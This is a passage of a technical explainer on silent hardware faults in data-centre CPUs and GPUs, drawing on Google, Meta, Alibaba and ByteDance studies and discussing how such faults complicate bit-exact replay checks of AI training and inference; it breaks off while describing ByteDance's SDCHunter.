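# Silent hardware faults and the verification of AI systems

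## What silent hardware faults are, and why checking AI needs repeatable arithmetic

Silent data corruption, or a silent fault, is a wrong result or an altered value that computer hardware produces without any error signal. For example, the processor in one Google server multiplied two numbers, stored the wrong product and moved on to the next instruction without an error message. In *ITHICA*, Vavelidou, Fuller and colleagues (2026) exposed the mistake by running the same multiplication twice in a row on the same inputs and comparing the products. The two differed, and often both were wrong. The server was one of more than 3,000 that Google suspected or knew to be defective, and only this one kind of multiplication ever failed on it.

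Training or running an AI model consists mostly of multiplications and additions, and the largest training runs use tens of thousands of chips for months. In a 2025 account of its own data centres, Meta puts silent faults at about one device in a thousand. At that rate, about twenty chips in a cluster of 20,000 would miscalculate. Such chips waste computing time and make it harder to verify what a company did with its AI chips. Anyone verifying this will eventually want to repeat a computation and compare the results, and a silent fault can make the results differ even when nobody has cheated.

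### Faults, errors and failures

A fault is a physical flaw or malfunction, such as a damaged transistor. It may cause an error, meaning a wrong bit in one of the chip's flip-flops, the circuits that each hold one bit between clock ticks. The error may then lead to a visible failure. If the program multiplies the wrong number by zero or never uses it, the output is still correct, which engineers call masking.

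An error that survives can crash the program, or the hardware or software can detect it and stop the program on purpose. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of faulty GPUs (the usual AI chips) at the Chinese company ByteDance, calls the second case a detected unrecoverable error. In both cases the operator learns that something went wrong. With silent corruption, the program can finish normally and deliver a wrong answer.

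The same defective chip may crash on one occasion and silently corrupt data on another. Billions of clock cycles can pass between an error and its first visible symptom, and by then the program may be running code that has nothing wrong with it. Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) point out in *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* that designers of large computer systems have often assumed that broken hardware stops at once.

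### Faults that strike once and faults that come back

A transient fault happens once, on healthy hardware. A neutron from cosmic rays, or an alpha particle from the chip's own packaging, passes through the silicon and frees electric charge, which flips a bit. The particle leaves no lasting damage, so the same chip can do the same calculation correctly a moment later.

A recurring fault comes from a damaged or worn device and returns on that device. Many papers call it "permanent", which can mislead because the flaw persists but the errors it causes can be intermittent. *SiliFuzz* (2021), a Google paper on automatic processor testing, describes several processors that sometimes got 2ˣ − 1 wrong. Each bad core seemed to produce the same wrong result whenever it failed, and that result differed from core to core.

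Mitra and colleagues attribute the irregularity to the chip's internal state, voltage, frequency and temperature, which can vary between runs. Temperature alone can determine whether a fault appears. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population*, a study of more than a million processors at Alibaba Cloud, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) describe a processor that failed a particular test only above 59 °C. It idled at about 45 °C, and several days of testing below 59 °C produced no failures.

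Vavelidou and colleagues tried to reproduce faults by cutting failing programs down to a single instruction. They ran that instruction in a loop for 100 hours on each core, using new inputs and the ones that had failed before. This reproduced the fault on only one of the servers they examined in detail, the one with the bad multiplication. So a retest that finds nothing is weak evidence that a chip is sound.

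Recurring faults are also the bigger problem in modern fleets. Meta reports them in one device in a thousand, compared with a historical figure of one fault per million devices for bit flips caused by radiation.

### What error-correcting memory leaves unprotected

Memory has long had a defence against flipped bits. The simplest version adds one bit to each group of stored bits so that the number of ones is even. The group 1011 has three ones, so the memory stores an extra 1 with it. If any single bit later flips, the count becomes odd. Error-correcting memory (ECC) keeps several extra bits, each computed over a different selection of the data, and the pattern of mismatches shows which bit flipped. Standard ECC repairs one flipped bit and detects two, according to Wang and colleagues.

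This protection starts only once the data reaches memory. Suppose a faulty arithmetic unit computes 3 × 5 and gets 14. The memory computes extra bits that match 14 and preserves that wrong value from then on. Wang and colleagues list this among the reasons why ECC works poorly against faulty processors. Zheng and colleagues found supporting evidence in ByteDance's GPUs, where they saw no correlation between a GPU's count of ECC errors and its silent faults.

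Some chips check part of their arithmetic, for example by comparing remainders, as in casting out nines. Safety-critical systems go further and run calculations two or three times. Mitra and colleagues judge that such duplication takes a great deal of energy, time and silicon area in ordinary data-centre chips.

### How an ageing chip comes to return a wrong bit

Many recurring faults come from manufacturing defects. Others come from wear, which matters most for hardware that has to run for years.

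A transistor is a switch that turns on when the voltage at its gate passes a threshold. With use, electric charge becomes trapped in and around the thin insulating layer beneath the gate, and the threshold creeps upward. Sarmadi, Surabhi and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Term and Short-Term Transistor Aging in Deep Neural Networks*, put the drift at about 50 millivolts over ten years. Its main effect on speed follows from a simple relation:

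delay ∝ 1 / (supply voltage − threshold voltage)

With a supply of 0.8 volts and an illustrative threshold of 0.3 volts, the difference between them shrinks from 0.5 to 0.45 volts over the ten years, and the delay grows by 11 per cent. If the chip runs at 0.6 volts to save power, the same drift increases the delay by 20 per cent.

Most of the drift comes early. *Proactive Runtime Detection of Aging-Related Silent Data Corruptions* (Ma, Ganaiem and colleagues, 2024) uses a model in which drift grows with the sixth root of the time under stress, so one year produces (1/10)^(1/6), or about 68 per cent, of the drift of ten years. Heat speeds up the drift, and some of it reverses when the stress ends. An idle circuit can still be under stress, because the stress comes from holding a transistor in one constant state. Rarely used parts of a chip can therefore age faster than busy ones.

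*Extending Silicon Lifetime* (Babu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, adds other mechanisms. Strong electric fields accelerate some charge carriers, called hot carriers, into the insulating layer, which they damage. In electromigration, the current in a wire pushes metal atoms along, so the wire thins, its resistance rises, and signals take longer to get through. The insulation can also break down. Defects accumulate in it over time, and more current leaks through the gate and heats the device (*Studying the Degradation of Propagation Delay on FPGAs at the European XFEL*, 2024).

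Slower transistors can produce a wrong bit because a chip runs on a clock. At each tick, the flip-flops store whatever value is on their input wires. Between ticks, signals pass through chains of transistors, and the delays along each chain add up. Suppose the clock ticks every 500 picoseconds and the slowest chain takes 460 when the chip is new. Designers leave this 40-picosecond margin deliberately and call it a guardband. If ageing lengthens every delay by 11 per cent, the signal takes about 511 picoseconds and arrives after the tick. The flip-flop then stores the old value, perhaps a 0 where there should be a 1. This triggers no alarm, because the circuit stores a bit at every tick whether or not the bit is correct.

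The example also shows why such faults depend on the data. An addition uses a long chain if a carry has to travel through many digits, which most additions don't require. Slowing the clock fixes signals that arrive late, but Ma and colleagues describe a worse case, in which a signal changes too soon after the tick and a slower clock does not help.

Sarmadi and colleagues simulated an image classifier built entirely in hardware to see what happens when the margin is too small. At 0.6 volts, moderate ageing (equivalent to transistors being under stress a fifth of the time) reduced its classification accuracy by 50 per cent. Chip makers normally leave margins to prevent this, so the result better illustrates the effect of inadequate margins than what to expect in data centres.

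Researchers disagree about how many silent faults in the field come from wear. Mitra and colleagues report that many of Google's chips go bad after installation, but much too early for end-of-life ageing, and they suspect manufacturing defects that worsen with use. Zheng and colleagues, who saw many of their GPUs fail only after months of service, attribute the failures to cumulative degradation. Wear can also be deliberate, so a worn-out circuit doesn't prove that a fault was accidental. *Targeted Wearout Attacks in Microprocessor Cores* (2025) shows that an ordinary user's program can age chosen circuits and cut their working life by a factor of up to 7.1.

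### Why the order of an addition matters

Healthy chips can disagree too, because of how computers write numbers. A floating-point number is scientific notation with a fixed number of digits, and any digits that don't fit are rounded off. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4.

- From left to right, 1,000 + 4 makes 1,004, which rounds to 1,000. Adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again.
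- Starting with the small numbers, 4 + 4 makes 8, and 1,000 + 8 makes 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

The true sum is 1,008, so both answers are inexact, but neither is the result of a malfunction. Computers round in the same way, but in binary and with more digits. In the common 32-bit format, 16,777,216 + 1 + 1 comes to 16,777,216 when added from left to right, and to 16,777,218 when the two ones are added first.

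A GPU splits a long sum into pieces and works on them at the same time, so a different split changes the order of addition and slightly changes the rounding. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) found that the software usually picks the order by a fixed rule. The order then changes only when something else does, such as the software version or the number of requests the GPU processes together. A few routines add partial sums in whatever order they finish, so repeating exactly the same computation can give a different result.

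Such differences between runs on healthy hardware are usually called nondeterminism. They are small, but some faults also produce small errors. One of the defective GPUs at ByteDance, for example, produced errors of less than 0.001. Size alone therefore cannot distinguish a fault from nondeterminism. Zheng and colleagues report that when the order of addition is fixed, healthy GPUs give bitwise identical results, equal in every binary digit. Rounding still occurs, but it is the same in every run, so any remaining difference must have another cause.

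### What one flipped bit does to a number

A 32-bit floating-point number has one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent, which sets the scale, and 23 for the fraction, which holds the digits. The computer stores 0.75 as 1.5 × 2⁻¹. A single flip has very different effects depending on where it lands:

| Bit that flips | 0.75 becomes |
|---|---|
| Lowest bit of the fraction | 0.75000006 |
| Highest bit of the fraction | 0.5 |
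| Sign | −0.75 |
| Lowest bit of the exponent | 1.5 |
| Highest bit of the exponent | about 2.55 × 10³⁸ |

The same flip in the highest exponent bit turns 1.5 into "not a number" (NaN), a special value that spreads through the calculations that use it.

Real faults tend to fall at the less noticeable end of the table. On Alibaba's faulty processors, Wang and colleagues found that flips in floating-point results mostly hit the fraction, probably because it is long and its arithmetic needs more complicated circuits. In 64-bit floating-point numbers, 99.9 per cent of the errors changed the value by less than 0.02 per cent, and in 32-bit ones, about 80 per cent changed it by less than 5 per cent. But in 32-bit integers, 40 per cent of the errors were larger than the correct value itself.

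According to earlier work that Sarmadi and colleagues review, neural networks tolerate most flips in the fraction, but flips in certain exponent bits do serious damage. This tolerance is more helpful to someone running a model than to someone checking one, because a check that accepts any answer within a few per cent would miss most of these faults, as well as a small deliberate change.

### Hashes, replay and the assumption behind them

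Exact comparison avoids that problem, and hashes make it efficient. A hash is a short fingerprint of a body of data that, for practical purposes, changes if any bit of the data changes. Two parties can therefore compare many gigabytes of intermediate results by exchanging a few dozen characters. But hashes don't show how far apart two results are, so a difference in the last digit causes the same mismatch as a completely different result. With uncontrolled nondeterminism, honest parties would repeatedly fail the comparison.

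The checker gets the second result by replay, restarting the computation from a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model and its training state) and running the same program on the same data. Training also uses random numbers, for instance to shuffle the data. Zheng and colleagues keep this randomness but record the numbers, or regenerate the same sequence, so that the replay makes the same random choices as the original.

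Replaying a job on the same chip can miss a fault, because a core like those described in *SiliFuzz* might give the same wrong value twice. Two different chips are unlikely to do so. If they disagree, however, the comparison does not show which one erred, and finding out takes at least a third run. Rerunning the job on the suspect chip may not settle the question, since a recurring fault may not occur in that run.

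Most checking of this sort assumes that the same program and inputs give the same output on any healthy chip. Zheng and colleagues base their diagnosis on this assumption, treating any deviation from a healthy GPU's output as a hardware fault. Cankaya tested it by running language models on rented NVIDIA GPUs. Different cards of the same GPU model gave identical outputs to the last bit, but only while the software, the number format, the division of work among GPUs and the number of simultaneous requests stayed the same. Different GPU models can give different outputs because their circuits are built to add numbers in different orders. Cankaya got around this with a program that runs on an ordinary processor and reproduces the rounding of several GPU models bit for bit.

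A verifier can ask for a record of all those conditions. Confirming that a chip is healthy is harder, since it can pass days of tests and still be faulty. If a provider reports every condition correctly and the hashes still do not match, the verifier cannot tell from the mismatch alone whether the provider changed the computation or had a faulty chip.

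## Faulty processor cores found at Google and Meta

Engineers have known since at least the 1960s that a defective processor can miscalculate and keep running, as *SiliFuzz* notes. But research on silent errors focused mostly on radiation, and companies stopped testing a new server once it had passed burn-in, a few hours to a couple of days of stress tests before it starts work. *Detecting silent data corruptions in the wild* (Dixit, Boyle and colleagues, 2022) explains that operators expected any later fault to show up in the machine's own health reports.

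Very large fleets showed that this was too optimistic. Meta dates its own search to 2016, when it noticed frequent problems among its servers, and it had regular testing in place by 2019. In 2021 Meta and Google each published an account of processor cores that got particular calculations wrong. (A core is one of the independent calculating units on a processor chip, and a server chip can have dozens.)

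### A file size of zero

Meta's case began with missing data. The company keeps many files compressed and unpacks them on request. Before unpacking a file, the software computes its size and skips the file if the size is zero. According to Meta's *Mitigating the effects of silent data corruption at scale*, a summary of the 2021 paper, this computation sometimes returned zero for files that were not empty. The software skipped those files, rows went missing from a database, and the system that queried the database eventually reported data loss.

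The engineers started with a job that ran on many machines and cut it down until it failed on a single machine, though only occasionally. The program was running several threads at once. When they made it run as a single thread, certain inputs failed every time on core 59.

The failing operation raised 1.1 to a power and dropped everything after the decimal point. Since 1.1⁵³ is about 156.2, the answer should have been 156, but core 59 always returned 0. It got 1.1⁵² right. Meta lists other errors from the same machine:

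| Calculation | Correct whole number | Result on the faulty machine |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1⁵² | 142 | 142 |
| 1.1⁵³ | 156 | 0 |
| 1.1³ | 1 | 0 |
| 1.1¹⁰⁷ | 26,854 | 32,809 |
| 1.1⁻³ | 0 | 1 |

Some of these errors are large, but none of the wrong results looks wrong by itself. Zero is a perfectly good file size.

Meta warns that such a fault can take months to trace, even for a company that owns the machines and can read the code. Once its engineers had traced this one, they had unusually good evidence, because anyone could compute 1.1⁵³ on core 59 and see the error. A provider who could hand over such a chip during an audit would have a strong case that a mismatch was an accident. The verifier would still need proof that the chip had done the disputed work.

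The engineers also turned the failing calculation into a test script and ran it on other servers. Several more machines failed it.

### A core that could decrypt only its own messages

At Google, a large data-analysis system began to give wrong answers after programmers changed a low-level software library. Govindaraju and Google colleagues (2021) report in *Cores that don't count* that the change was harmless in itself, but it made the servers use some rare instructions more heavily, and a small number of cores executed those instructions wrongly. The paper calls such cores "mercurial" and reports a few per several thousand machines.

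A small change in code can make an apparently sound core start producing errors. Chips that pass a company's tests with one version of its software may therefore fail with the next. When errors start right after a software update, investigators can also mistakenly blame the update.

One of Google's cores made a consistent mistake in AES, the standard method of encrypting data. The core recovered the original text when it decrypted its own output, but decrypting that output on any other core produced gibberish.

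A toy cipher shows how two errors can cancel. Suppose the cipher moves each letter three places along the alphabet, but a faulty core always moves it four. The core encrypts HELLO as LIPPS, where a healthy one would produce KHOOR. To decrypt LIPPS, the faulty core moves each letter back four places and gets HELLO. A healthy core moves the letters back three places and gets IFMMP.

The Google core would have passed an obvious test of encryption, encrypting a message and decrypting it again, because that test shows only that the two operations undo each other. Running one operation twice on the same core has a similar weakness. For example, core 59 would have returned 0 for 1.1⁵³ both times. If one chip both computes an AI model's output and confirms it, the confirmation provides little evidence about faults that repeat exactly.

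The remedy is to check computations on a different core, which takes extra computing power. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) built Orthrus, a system that sets some cores aside for this validation. When they injected errors, one validation core caught 87 per cent of the corruptions, two caught 91 per cent and four caught 96 per cent. Whether a real fleet would see similar rates depends on how closely the injected errors resemble real ones. Wang and colleagues found that the usual models of failure match real defects poorly, because they assume independent bit flips at random positions, while a real defect tends to flip the same bits repeatedly.

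### How Google searches for bad cores

Google's SiliFuzz also relies on comparing chips. Each test is a program, typically under 100 bytes of machine code, stored with the chip's starting state and expected final state. Any other final state suggests a defect.

Good tests are hard to design because Google doesn't have the manufacturers' circuit designs. Its engineers therefore use fuzzing, feeding a program huge numbers of varied inputs to reach its seldom-used parts. They fuzz software that imitates a processor or decodes its instructions, reasoning that an input that reaches a seldom-used part of this software may also reach one in the real chip. They keep a test only if it ends in the same state on every type of processor Google uses. By 2021 this had produced about 500,000 tests.

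SiliFuzz runs on servers while they do ordinary work, using a few cores at a time for up to two minutes and covering the whole machine over time. About 45 per cent of its findings were defects that no other tool available to the team had identified. Some machines failed almost at once, while others needed days of testing to produce a single error. The team counts a machine as defective only if the same problem recurs on the same core over several days, so its results leave out the least regular faults.

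### Alibaba's study of a million processors

Google and Meta gave only rough numbers. Wang and colleagues published a more exact rate in 2023, after testing more than a million processors at Alibaba Cloud over 32 months, in 28 data centres across 14 countries. They found silent faults in 3.61 of every 10,000 processors, and the manufacturer confirmed every faulty chip they reported. The rate varied between processor designs from 0.082 to 9.29 per 10,000, and newer designs did no better than older ones.

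Alibaba tests its processors at four points:

| When the test took place | Faulty processors found per 10,000 |
|---|---|
| After delivery from the factory | 0.776 |
| After delivery to the data centre | 0.18 |
| After system installation, before going into service | 2.306 |
| In regular tests during service | 0.348 |

About 90 per cent of the faulty processors failed before they had done any work for a customer, so years of service cannot have worn them out. This supports the view that manufacturing defects cause most silent faults, at least in ordinary processors. A single round of testing can miss many faults, since the largest group of processors failed at the third stage, after passing two earlier rounds. Some of the chips that failed in service had also passed several rounds of regular tests.

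Alibaba and Google report different results on how many of a chip's cores a fault affects. In *SiliFuzz*, nearly all cases involved a single physical core, and a handful involved many. At Alibaba, about half of the faulty processors had defects on every core. Wang and colleagues think their tests were better at finding problems in how cores share data. Of the 27 chips they examined closely, 8 had faults of that type, which only a test running several threads can detect. Each SiliFuzz test runs in a single thread, which probably explains part of the difference.

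Temperature had a strong effect on some of the chips. In 6 of the 27, the error rate f rose exponentially with the core temperature T:

log₁₀ f = a + bT

Here a and b are constants for a given chip and test program, so each extra degree multiplies the error rate by the same factor. This explained several results that had puzzled the team. One core failed only when its neighbours were busy, because they shared its cooling, though not the defective part, and their work heated it. Another processor failed a test only if a more strenuous one had run just before. On a third, errors became rarer after an update to the testing software, because the new version ran more efficiently and produced less heat.

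Replay may miss a faulty core, because the core may give the right answer if its neighbours are idle during the second run. Heavy use of the defective instruction also raised the error rate at a nearly constant temperature, so replaying a short extract from a long job may not trigger the fault either.

Testing every chip at high temperature for a long time would find more faults but could damage the processors. Wang and colleagues instead built a tool called Farron, which briefly throttles a chip's work when the chip gets too warm and gives most of the testing time to programs that have found faults before. In one part of the fleet, 560 of the 633 test programs had never found a fault. Farron cut a round of regular tests from 10.55 hours to 1.02 hours and caught more of the known errors on a set of faulty chips. It might be worse at catching entirely new kinds of fault, since the programs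 that could reveal them get less time. Wang and Zhang's later article, *Revisiting CPU Silent Data Corruptions in Modern Datacenters*, still calls existing strategies inefficient, partly because they rest on assumptions that do not fully match how data centres operate.

### Why the published rates differ

Meta's 2025 figure of about one silent fault per thousand devices is almost three times Alibaba's rate, but the companies were counting different things. The difference does not mean that chips got worse in the meantime, because Dixit and colleagues had already given the same round number for Meta in 2022.

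Google counted bad cores relative to the number of machines, and the rate changes if it is calculated per processor or per core. Suppose "a few per several thousand" means 3 bad cores in 5,000 machines, each with two 25-core processors. The rate is then 6 per 10,000 machines, 3 per 10,000 processors, or about 1 in 83,000 cores. On these assumptions, Google's rate is close to Alibaba's, and Wang and colleagues consider their result consistent with what Google and Meta reported.

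Alibaba counted whole processors, including those that never entered service. Meta's 2025 post counts "devices", a broader group, and links its figure to the dense circuits of AI accelerators. It does not give a testing period or separate new chips from those in use. ByteDance has measured fault rates for GPUs specifically. Computer Architecture Today, a blog for researchers in the field, gives a rate of about 1 in 1,000 for processors at all three companies, which overstates what Alibaba measured.

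Someone planning a cluster of 20,000 chips would expect about 7 faulty ones at Alibaba's overall rate, 20 at Meta's rate, and fewer than one at the rate from Alibaba's in-service tests alone. This last estimate assumes thorough testing before the chips enter service. It also misses some faults, because Wang and colleagues found some that their test programs could not detect.

### Meta's three ways of finding faults

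No test can try every input. Multiplying two 64-bit numbers allows 2¹²⁸ combinations, which would take about 10²² years to test at a billion per second, and a faulty core may get nearly all of them right. A core may also fail a test that it once passed. Dixit and colleagues ran the same sequence of calculations on one device every day, and the first failure came after six months. Because the test had not changed, this is better evidence of wear than a fault that is simply found late. Meta therefore tests its servers throughout their working lives.

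Meta's Fleetscanner tool tests servers already out of service for an upgrade or repair. The tests can run for minutes and put a heavy load on the hardware, and each result is compared with a known correct answer. In an earlier post on the method, Meta reported that each machine went about 180 days between tests on average. By 2025, Fleetscanner covered the whole fleet every 45 to 60 days. A core that goes bad just after a test can still corrupt data for weeks.

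Ripple closes much of that gap by running very short tests alongside a server's normal work. In 2022 it ran about 2.5 billion tests a month, lasting 40 milliseconds on average, and it can now cover the fleet in days. Its tests must not disturb the applications running on the same server, which limits what they can find.

Dixit and colleagues compared the two tools on one family of processor defects. Both could find 70 per cent of the faults, but Ripple needed about 15 days and Fleetscanner about six months. Only Fleetscanner found another 23 per cent. Only Ripple found the remaining 7 per cent, because some defects appear when a core switches rapidly between test instructions and other work, which never happens during a long uninterrupted test. These are percentages of the faults that at least one tool detected, so the comparison does not measure how many faults both tools missed.

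Hardware Sentinel, the newest of the three, looks for faulty cores without running tests. It analyses the exceptions that applications raise after errors such as an attempt to use an invalid memory address, and looks for cores where they are unusually common. Exceptions that keep recurring on the same core suggest a hardware defect, because a software bug should cause them on many cores. Since Hardware Sentinel uses failures that happen anyway, machines can stay in service and nobody has to guess in advance which calculation will fail. Meta says that it outperforms the testing methods by 41 per cent, but does not define the measure.

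The method works because many defective cores cause crashes as well as silent errors. If a core's wrong results never lead to an exception, Hardware Sentinel has nothing to analyse. It also requires detailed failure records from the whole fleet, which an outside verifier would have to get from the provider.

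## Faulty GPUs in ByteDance's training clusters

GPUs do nearly all the arithmetic in training a large language model. At OSDI 2026, a conference on computer systems, ByteDance published two studies of silent faults in its GPUs. One presents AEGIS, which checks calculations while a model is training. The other presents SDCHunter, which engineers use to find a faulty GPU after a training job starts behaving strangely.

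Training changes a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, in many thousands of small steps. In each step the GPUs run a batch of text through the model, measure how badly it predicted that text (the loss) and calculate how each parameter should change (the gradient). The GPUs then combine their gradients, so an error on one GPU can quickly spread to all the others.

### Eighteen incidents, three of them visible

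*Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes running AEGIS for a total of 35 million GPU-hours on ByteDance training jobs of around 10,000 GPUs. AEGIS detected 18 incidents of silent corruption on 13 GPUs. Only three caused a visible failure, such as a loss that turned into NaN, and training carried on in the other 15.

A company without such a system could therefore say in good faith that nothing had gone wrong and still fail a verifier's replay of part of the run. It would also have no record of the fault to explain the failure.

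All of the faults recurred, and the gap between errors on the same GPU ranged from seconds to days. In one case a diagnostic tool had reported a memory fault, but after a reboot the GPU passed every offline test, so an inspector testing it then would have found nothing wrong. A month later AEGIS detected it corrupting data again, and the tool reported the same memory fault.

### Checking a matrix multiplication by its row sums

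Most of the arithmetic in a language model is multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. To compute one entry of the product AB, the GPU takes a row of A and a column of B, multiplies them number by number and adds the results. Suppose A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The top left entry of AB is then 1 × 5 + 2 × 7 = 19.

AEGIS checks such products with a simple identity:

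(AB)1 = A(B1)

Here 1 is a column of ones, and multiplying a matrix by it adds up each row. The left side gives the row sums of the finished product. The right side gets the same sums with less computation by adding up each row of B first, which gives 11 and 15, and then multiplying A by those two sums.

| Row | Entries of AB | Sum of the entries | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19, 22 | 41 | 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41 |
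| 2 | 43, 50 | 93 | 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93 |

If a faulty GPU returns 54 instead of 50, the second row adds up to 97, while the shortcut still gives 93. The mismatch also shows which row is wrong. Two errors in one row can cancel out, for example if 43 also became 39, but that would be unlikely.

For large matrices the check is cheap. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices takes a billion multiplications, and the shortcut takes a million.

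Rounding makes the method harder to use. Models often train in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant decimal digits. The two totals then differ a little even on a healthy GPU, and this difference can hide a real error. However, the GPU adds up each entry in a 32-bit format and rounds it to 16 bits only at the end, so AEGIS takes its row sums before that rounding. Lei and colleagues tested this by inserting artificial errors. Sums taken before the rounding revealed nearly all errors of a size that sums taken afterwards missed completely. The later sums became reliable only when the errors were about 10,000 times larger.

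The totals still differ somewhat, so AEGIS sets a tolerance based on the differences it has recently measured. When a multiplication exceeds the tolerance, AEGIS saves the suspicious part and recalculates it later, mostly when a GPU would otherwise be waiting for data. It reports a fault only if the two results are not bitwise identical.

AEGIS also has a checksum for attention, the part of a language model that combines information from different words in a text. Attention uses sets of weights, and each set adds up to 1. Splitting 10 with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, for example, gives 5, 3 and 2, which still add up to 10. One step of the gradient calculation splits values this way, so AEGIS compares the total before the split with the total after it. If an earlier error corrupts the weights, the totals will no longer match, so this one comparison checks several calculations and takes little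 compute.

### Comparing calculations that training already repeats

Training already does some calculations twice. Keeping every intermediate result until the gradient calculation would take too much memory, so the software discards many of them and recomputes them when needed. If the order of addition is fixed, a healthy GPU gets bitwise identical results both times. AEGIS reduces each result to a short fingerprint and compares the two. Each bit of the fingerprint records whether the numbers in the result have an odd or even count of ones in that position, so any single flipped bit changes the fingerprint.

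This comparison caught 12 of the 18 incidents, partly because it covers many kinds of operation. It also exposed a GPU that saved a number in memory and later read it back with one bit changed. ECC should have repaired the flip but did not react. In the SDCHunter study, Zheng and colleagues ruled out memory as the source of the faults they studied, so such ECC failures may be rare.

This comparison runs both calculations on the same GPU, so it misses errors that repeat exactly, like those from Meta's core 59. Lei and colleagues report that every fault they observed was intermittent, but their main method could hardly have detected any other kind.

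AEGIS partly guards against this by comparing the checksum differences of GPUs that are doing the same operation. It warns if one GPU's difference is far outside the normal range, for instance a million times larger. It gave 21 warnings. Eleven came from GPUs whose faults the engineers could reproduce, and six from one GPU that looked suspicious for a month, although no offline tool could reproduce its fault. Another three came early in training, when unusual values are common, and were probably false alarms.

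All this slowed training by 0.86 per cent, which is equivalent to losing the work of 86 GPUs in a cluster of 10,000. Running every calculation twice would take another 10,000 GPUs. The slowdown is so small partly because AEGIS computes checksums for only a sample of the multiplications. In tests on up to 1,024 GPUs, checking every multiplication slowed training by about 2.4 per cent on average.

Software bugs can also cause mismatches. One AEGIS alarm led the engineers to a bug in the training software, which had written data outside its allotted memory. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes the training of the Laguna language models, says that hash checks mostly caught silent corruption from defective GPUs. In one case, a machine's bad arithmetic drove the overall size of the gradient up to about a million. The checks also revealed subtle software bugs, such as ones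 that made copies of the model diverge. A verifier who finds a mismatch therefore has to consider honest programming mistakes as well as faulty chips and cheating.

### Why standard tests missed six of eight faulty machines

Lei and colleagues ran the manufacturer's diagnostic tests on eight machines that had already corrupted data. The tests took hours and detected two of them. AEGIS detected all eight when each machine ran a training task ten times. AEGIS may have had an advantage, since it had probably found many of these machines in the first place.

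ByteDance had earlier measured a detection rate of about 70 per cent for such diagnostics. Lei and colleagues attribute the lower rate here, two out of eight, to screening. All eight GPUs had passed strict stress tests before they entered the cluster, so their faults were the kind that stress tests tend to miss. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well the diagnostics work on new hardware.

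Some faults go undetected because they rarely occur. One GPU trained a small language model 50 times with identical settings, and only one run went wrong. The engineers traced the fault to a matrix multiplication and repeated it 920,000 times. One entry in the result should have been −8.58 × 10²⁰, but the GPU occasionally returned a value near zero, a large number with the wrong sign, or infinity.

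Zheng and colleagues measured how often faults recurred by replaying the work in which they were first detected. Some GPUs gave a wrong result in every replay, while the lowest error rate was 0.000001 per cent, or one in 100 million.

These rates determine how long a test has to run. An engineer needs about 30,000 replays to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a fault that occurs once in 10,000 replays. Zheng and colleagues estimate that diagnosing one such GPU through plain repetition would take nearly three times as much computing power as the entire training run. The rarest faults require about 300 million replays for the same chance. A provider may be unable to demonstrate a fault that rare even when it is real, and could also claim one that doesn't exist.

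A fault may also need a particular operation to trigger it. The 23 faulty GPUs in the SDCHunter study first failed in nine different operations. Four failed first in ordinary matrix multiplication, and four in an operation specific to "mixture of experts" models, which send each piece of text through only some of their parts. Three failed first in attention, and the other 12 in six other operations.

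Zheng and colleagues looked more closely at four GPUs with faulty matrix multiplication. All four worked correctly in the two 16-bit number formats tested, but each failed in at least one of the 32-bit and 64-bit formats. The researchers suspect that high-precision circuits fail more often because they are larger and more complex, though four GPUs are too few to establish that.

A test that uses the right operation and format may still miss a fault that depends on the input values. One GPU miscalculated only when its inputs fell within certain ranges, while two others erred across the whole range tested. Lei and colleagues likewise found a GPU whose errors disappeared when they scaled its inputs up or down.

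Detailed monitoring can also hide a fault. When Zheng and colleagues added it to two defective GPUs, the error rates fell, probably because the extra work changed the timing inside the chips. Errors that had not occurred before also appeared. A verifier who replays a job with extra monitoring may therefore not reproduce what happened in the original run.

Engineers can sometimes trace a fault to a particular circuit. One GPU in the AEGIS study produced errors in a regular pattern, usually four neighbouring entries at a time. Lei and colleagues traced all of them to one execution unit, number 94, which made errors only when it used its special circuits for matrix multiplication. It handled the same inputs correctly on its general-purpose circuits. An honest provider could use evidence from such a GPU, as with core 59, to help show that a mismatch was an accident.

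### Faults that appear after a year of service

The 23 GPUs in the SDCHunter study first showed their faults at very different ages:

| When the fault first appeared | Share of faulty GPUs |
|---|---|
| During burn-in | 25% |
| Within the first two months of service | 25% |
| Within six months | 10% |
| Around one year after deployment | 40% |

This is quite unlike Alibaba's experience with ordinary processors, where about 90 per cent of the faulty chips failed before doing any work for a customer. Zheng and colleagues cite an analysis in which the GPU vendor concluded that months of intensive calculation gradually change the electrical resistance of the circuits. They also observed that a GPU's error rate typically rises once it has begun to fail, as one would expect from wear.

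Some of the faults found late may have been present from the start, since a fault that occurs once in millions of operations could take a year to be noticed. The numbers are also small, as 40 per cent of 23 GPUs is about nine. Calculating from these shares how the risk changes over time would also require knowing how many healthy GPUs of each age were in service.

Either way, burn-in removed only about a quarter of the GPUs that turned out to be faulty, so operators have to keep testing GPUs in service, as Meta does with its servers.

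### How SDCHunter finds one GPU among thousands

A silent fault often looks like a software bug. In one ByteDance job, a GPU made an error while preparing data for different parts of the model. The program crashed only later, when two pieces of data had incompatible sizes, and the error message pointed to a line of code that was correct.

In another case, engineers started ten training runs from the same checkpoint. The loss spiked in the first two runs, stayed normal in the next two, and spiked again in several later ones, each time at a different step. A software bug would normally appear at the same point every time, so the engineers suspected the hardware. They eventually took the affected machines out of service and confirmed that one GPU was defective. Zheng and colleagues write that such investigations can take days or weeks because engineers usually consider every possible software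 problem first.

ByteDance had already used replay to find faulty machines. Its earlier system arranges the machines in a grid and replays the work on each row separately, then on each column. The suspect is the machine where a failing row crosses a failing column. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025), which describes that system, says this method takes significant resources and calls for more efficient methods, because silent faults become more frequent as training jobs grow.

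SDCHunter narrows the search in two steps. A large training job usually runs many copies of the model in parallel on different data. Each copy occupies a group of GPUs, and within each group the model's layers are divided into consecutive stages.

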